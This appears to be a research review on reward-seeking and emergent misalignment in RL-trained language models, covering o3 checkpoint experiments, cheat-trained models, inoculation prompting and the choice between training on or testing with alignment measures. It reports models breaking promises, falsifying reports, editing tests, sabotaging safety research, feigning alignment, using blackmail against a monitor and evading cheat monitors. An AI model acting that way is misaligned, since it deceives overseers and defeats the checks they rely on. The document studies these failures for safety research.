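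A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it favors the users' preference. The two preferences have to conflict, because a model given information only about the grader's preference may infer that users share it, as happened in early trials without a conflict.

The team applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of style, grew from early to late checkpoints, whether the rival authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of those three rivals against each other, so o3 hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority.

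The method also worked for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

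Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so it may already have assumed this about the grader. Reading that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even though, according to the same documents, the company's leadership had the opposite preference. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

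Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models that learned to edit the tests they were supposed to pass. The average gap on the list-building feature was 86 points in favour of the grader for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

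The trend over training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model would have. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. Later checkpoints might also absorb or recall the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. The method also sometimes gives the wrong answer. A model they trained to please users still appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which they attribute to weak training.

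In a December 2026 reply, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on verifiable rewards. The effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the measurement may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to find a reliable recipe for the documents, and had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

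*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, explains why a perfect grader would not remove the problem. A reward-seeking model trained with one would behave well when graded, but might not when grading is absent or has no consequences. Penalising bad behaviour may not fix this either, because the model can respond by revising its beliefs about what the grader rewards in that situation. It would then pass the same test next time because it was still seeking reward.

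### When reward-seeking spreads

Reward-seeking is one of many strategies a policy might pick up, so researchers have begun to ask which strategies training favours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for GRPO. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of outputs, with an average advantage of Ā. In each batch, the logarithm of its weight in the policy changes by

$$\Delta\theta=c\,p\,\bar A$$

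where c is a constant of the training recipe. If the behaviour's rewards lie g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, then Ā = g(1−p). The alternatives lose as much as the behaviour gains, so its log-odds rise by 2c·g·p(1−p) per batch. As with the loopholes in a judge, what spreads first depends on both frequency and reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that combining these two quantities predicts changes during reinforcement learning better than the starting rate alone.

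The formula also helps explain why reward-seeking might depend on how varied the training environments are. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which appears in 1% of outputs there and is useless elsewhere. Reward-seeking appears in only 0.1% of outputs but works equally well in every environment. The tricks and reward-seeking have the same g, and the developer can run at most 100 batches.

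| Number of environments | Batches that reinforce each trick | Rise in a trick's log-odds | Rise in reward-seeking's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The rises are in units of c·g and are calculated for rates near their starting values. Each trick spreads faster than reward-seeking when there are five environments, but with a hundred, reward-seeking spreads ten times as fast as any one trick because every batch reinforces it.

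*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) makes this prediction within a more general framework, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common and was tested on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diversity it needs to become the favoured strategy. In the example above, making it ten times rarer would raise the break-even point from 10 environments to 100.

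Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related argument about simplicity, that a single goal that applies in every context gets reinforced in more circumstances than a collection of narrow habits. This favours general strategies rather than reward-seeking in particular, because an honest wish to do the task as intended also applies everywhere, as does skill at arithmetic. Where the grader is accurate, following the developers' intentions gets as much reward as aiming for a high score, and how common each strategy is at the start may then decide which one spreads. Geodesic, a research group, uses another toy model to show how much can depend on the language model's state before reinforcement learning begins. Where the grader is wrong, aiming for a high score gets more reward, so a more accurate grader should at least reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking.

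### Misalignment after learning to cheat

A policy can also acquire values much worse than a wish for reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ends the program with a success code before any test runs. In unrelated tests, the model that had learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned.

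The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but it did not become misaligned more broadly, perhaps because cheating with permission no longer implied anything about its character.

This comparison is strong evidence that a score does not determine a policy's values. In both cases the scorer accepted the same false solutions and the policy learned to produce them, but a few words in the prompt changed what else the policy learned. The study is weaker evidence about reliable scorers, since its scorer rewarded outputs that were plainly bad.

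Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with an inoculation prompt stayed about as aligned as models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues also got their models to cheat consistently, but the resulting misalignment was inconsistent. In the runs they highlight from models trained on synthetic documents about the cheats, average misalignment ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, but the rate reached 65% on a test that invites the model to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha's team saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.

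Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model from misalignment by training it, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model's responses seemed to reflect this view. They described cheating favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of the model's own cheating outputs. But after learning to cheat, the model was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Some of this misalignment appeared before reinforcement learning, in a test where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, but the difference remained significant when that test was excluded.

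The method did work when the documents linked cheating to specific ethical positions that the model had not associated with it before. The researchers conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. Their result also matters for evaluating a model by its outputs, because any grader that questioned the model about its views would have judged the treatment a success.

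### Rewarding good traits

If bad behaviour can spread from coding tasks to everything else, good behaviour might spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by training two models with equal compute. They trained the baseline on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that mix with realistic conversations in which a rubric rewarded one of the fifteen traits. In one conversation, the user asks about a medical study that the assistant cited but nobody can find. A good answer retracts the claim without inventing another source.

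The model with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations that were not part of its training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on 3. In a stricter version of the experiment, the conversations were only about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. The model trained on all the subjects was also better at resisting prompts designed to make it behave harmfully, and it lost less of its alignment when the team fine-tuned it to give unsafe medical answers.

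This is the best evidence that a policy can acquire something like the values behind a score. It isn't conclusive, because a reward-seeker that recognises an evaluation would also do well on it. A natural way to test for reward-seeking would be to give the two models contrasting beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the sources of the added resistance need further work.

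The effect may also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve.

### Training on a measure or testing with it

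A developer who finds a good measure of alignment can use it as part of the reward or as a test of the finished model. Using it in the reward tends to make it unreliable as a test. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens to monitors that penalise cheating. Some policies learn to cheat in ways that a monitor misses, so a monitor that was useful early in training may fail to detect cheating later.

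This is a good reason to keep some measures out of training. For example, after its incidents, Anthropic added a test in which a hacking exercise has a faulty setup, so the only way to succeed is to attack something out of bounds. If the company also trained its models on that exercise, a pass would be weaker evidence that they respect limits elsewhere.

But holding a measure back isn't always better. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a model which passes the test is aligned:

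$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

Training on the measure usually lowers the last fraction, but it may raise the fraction before it by making aligned models more common. In these invented cases, every model passes the test after training on the measure, so the test becomes useless.

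| Use of the measure | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Training, with a large benefit | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Training, with a small benefit | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The test triples the odds of alignment, so training on the measure is worthwhile only if it more than triples them. It does in the second row but not in the third.

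The choice also depends on how many training runs the developer can do. With the test held back, 42% of runs pass, so the developer needs about 2.4 runs on average to get one that passes. If the developer can do only one run and will release the model whatever the result, training on the measure is better even with the small benefit (30% against 20%). A developer who would cancel the release after a failure has more reason to hold the test back.

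Training runs that use nearly the same method tend to fail for the same reason, so after five failures, changing the method makes more sense than trying a sixth time. Using a test to choose among finished models also makes the test less reliable, though slowly. Picking the best of ten applies only about 1.4 nats of optimisation, by the formula for best-of-n sampling, which is far less than training on the measure for hundreds of updates.

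Hu and colleagues propose using a monitor in training without penalising what it detects. When the monitor flags cheating, their method confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented both the cheating the monitor had caught and cheating it had missed.

A developer with several measures can train on some and keep others for testing. The test measures need to have different weaknesses from those used in the reward, so tests in unfamiliar situations or probes not used in training are better choices than a second judge with the same rubric.
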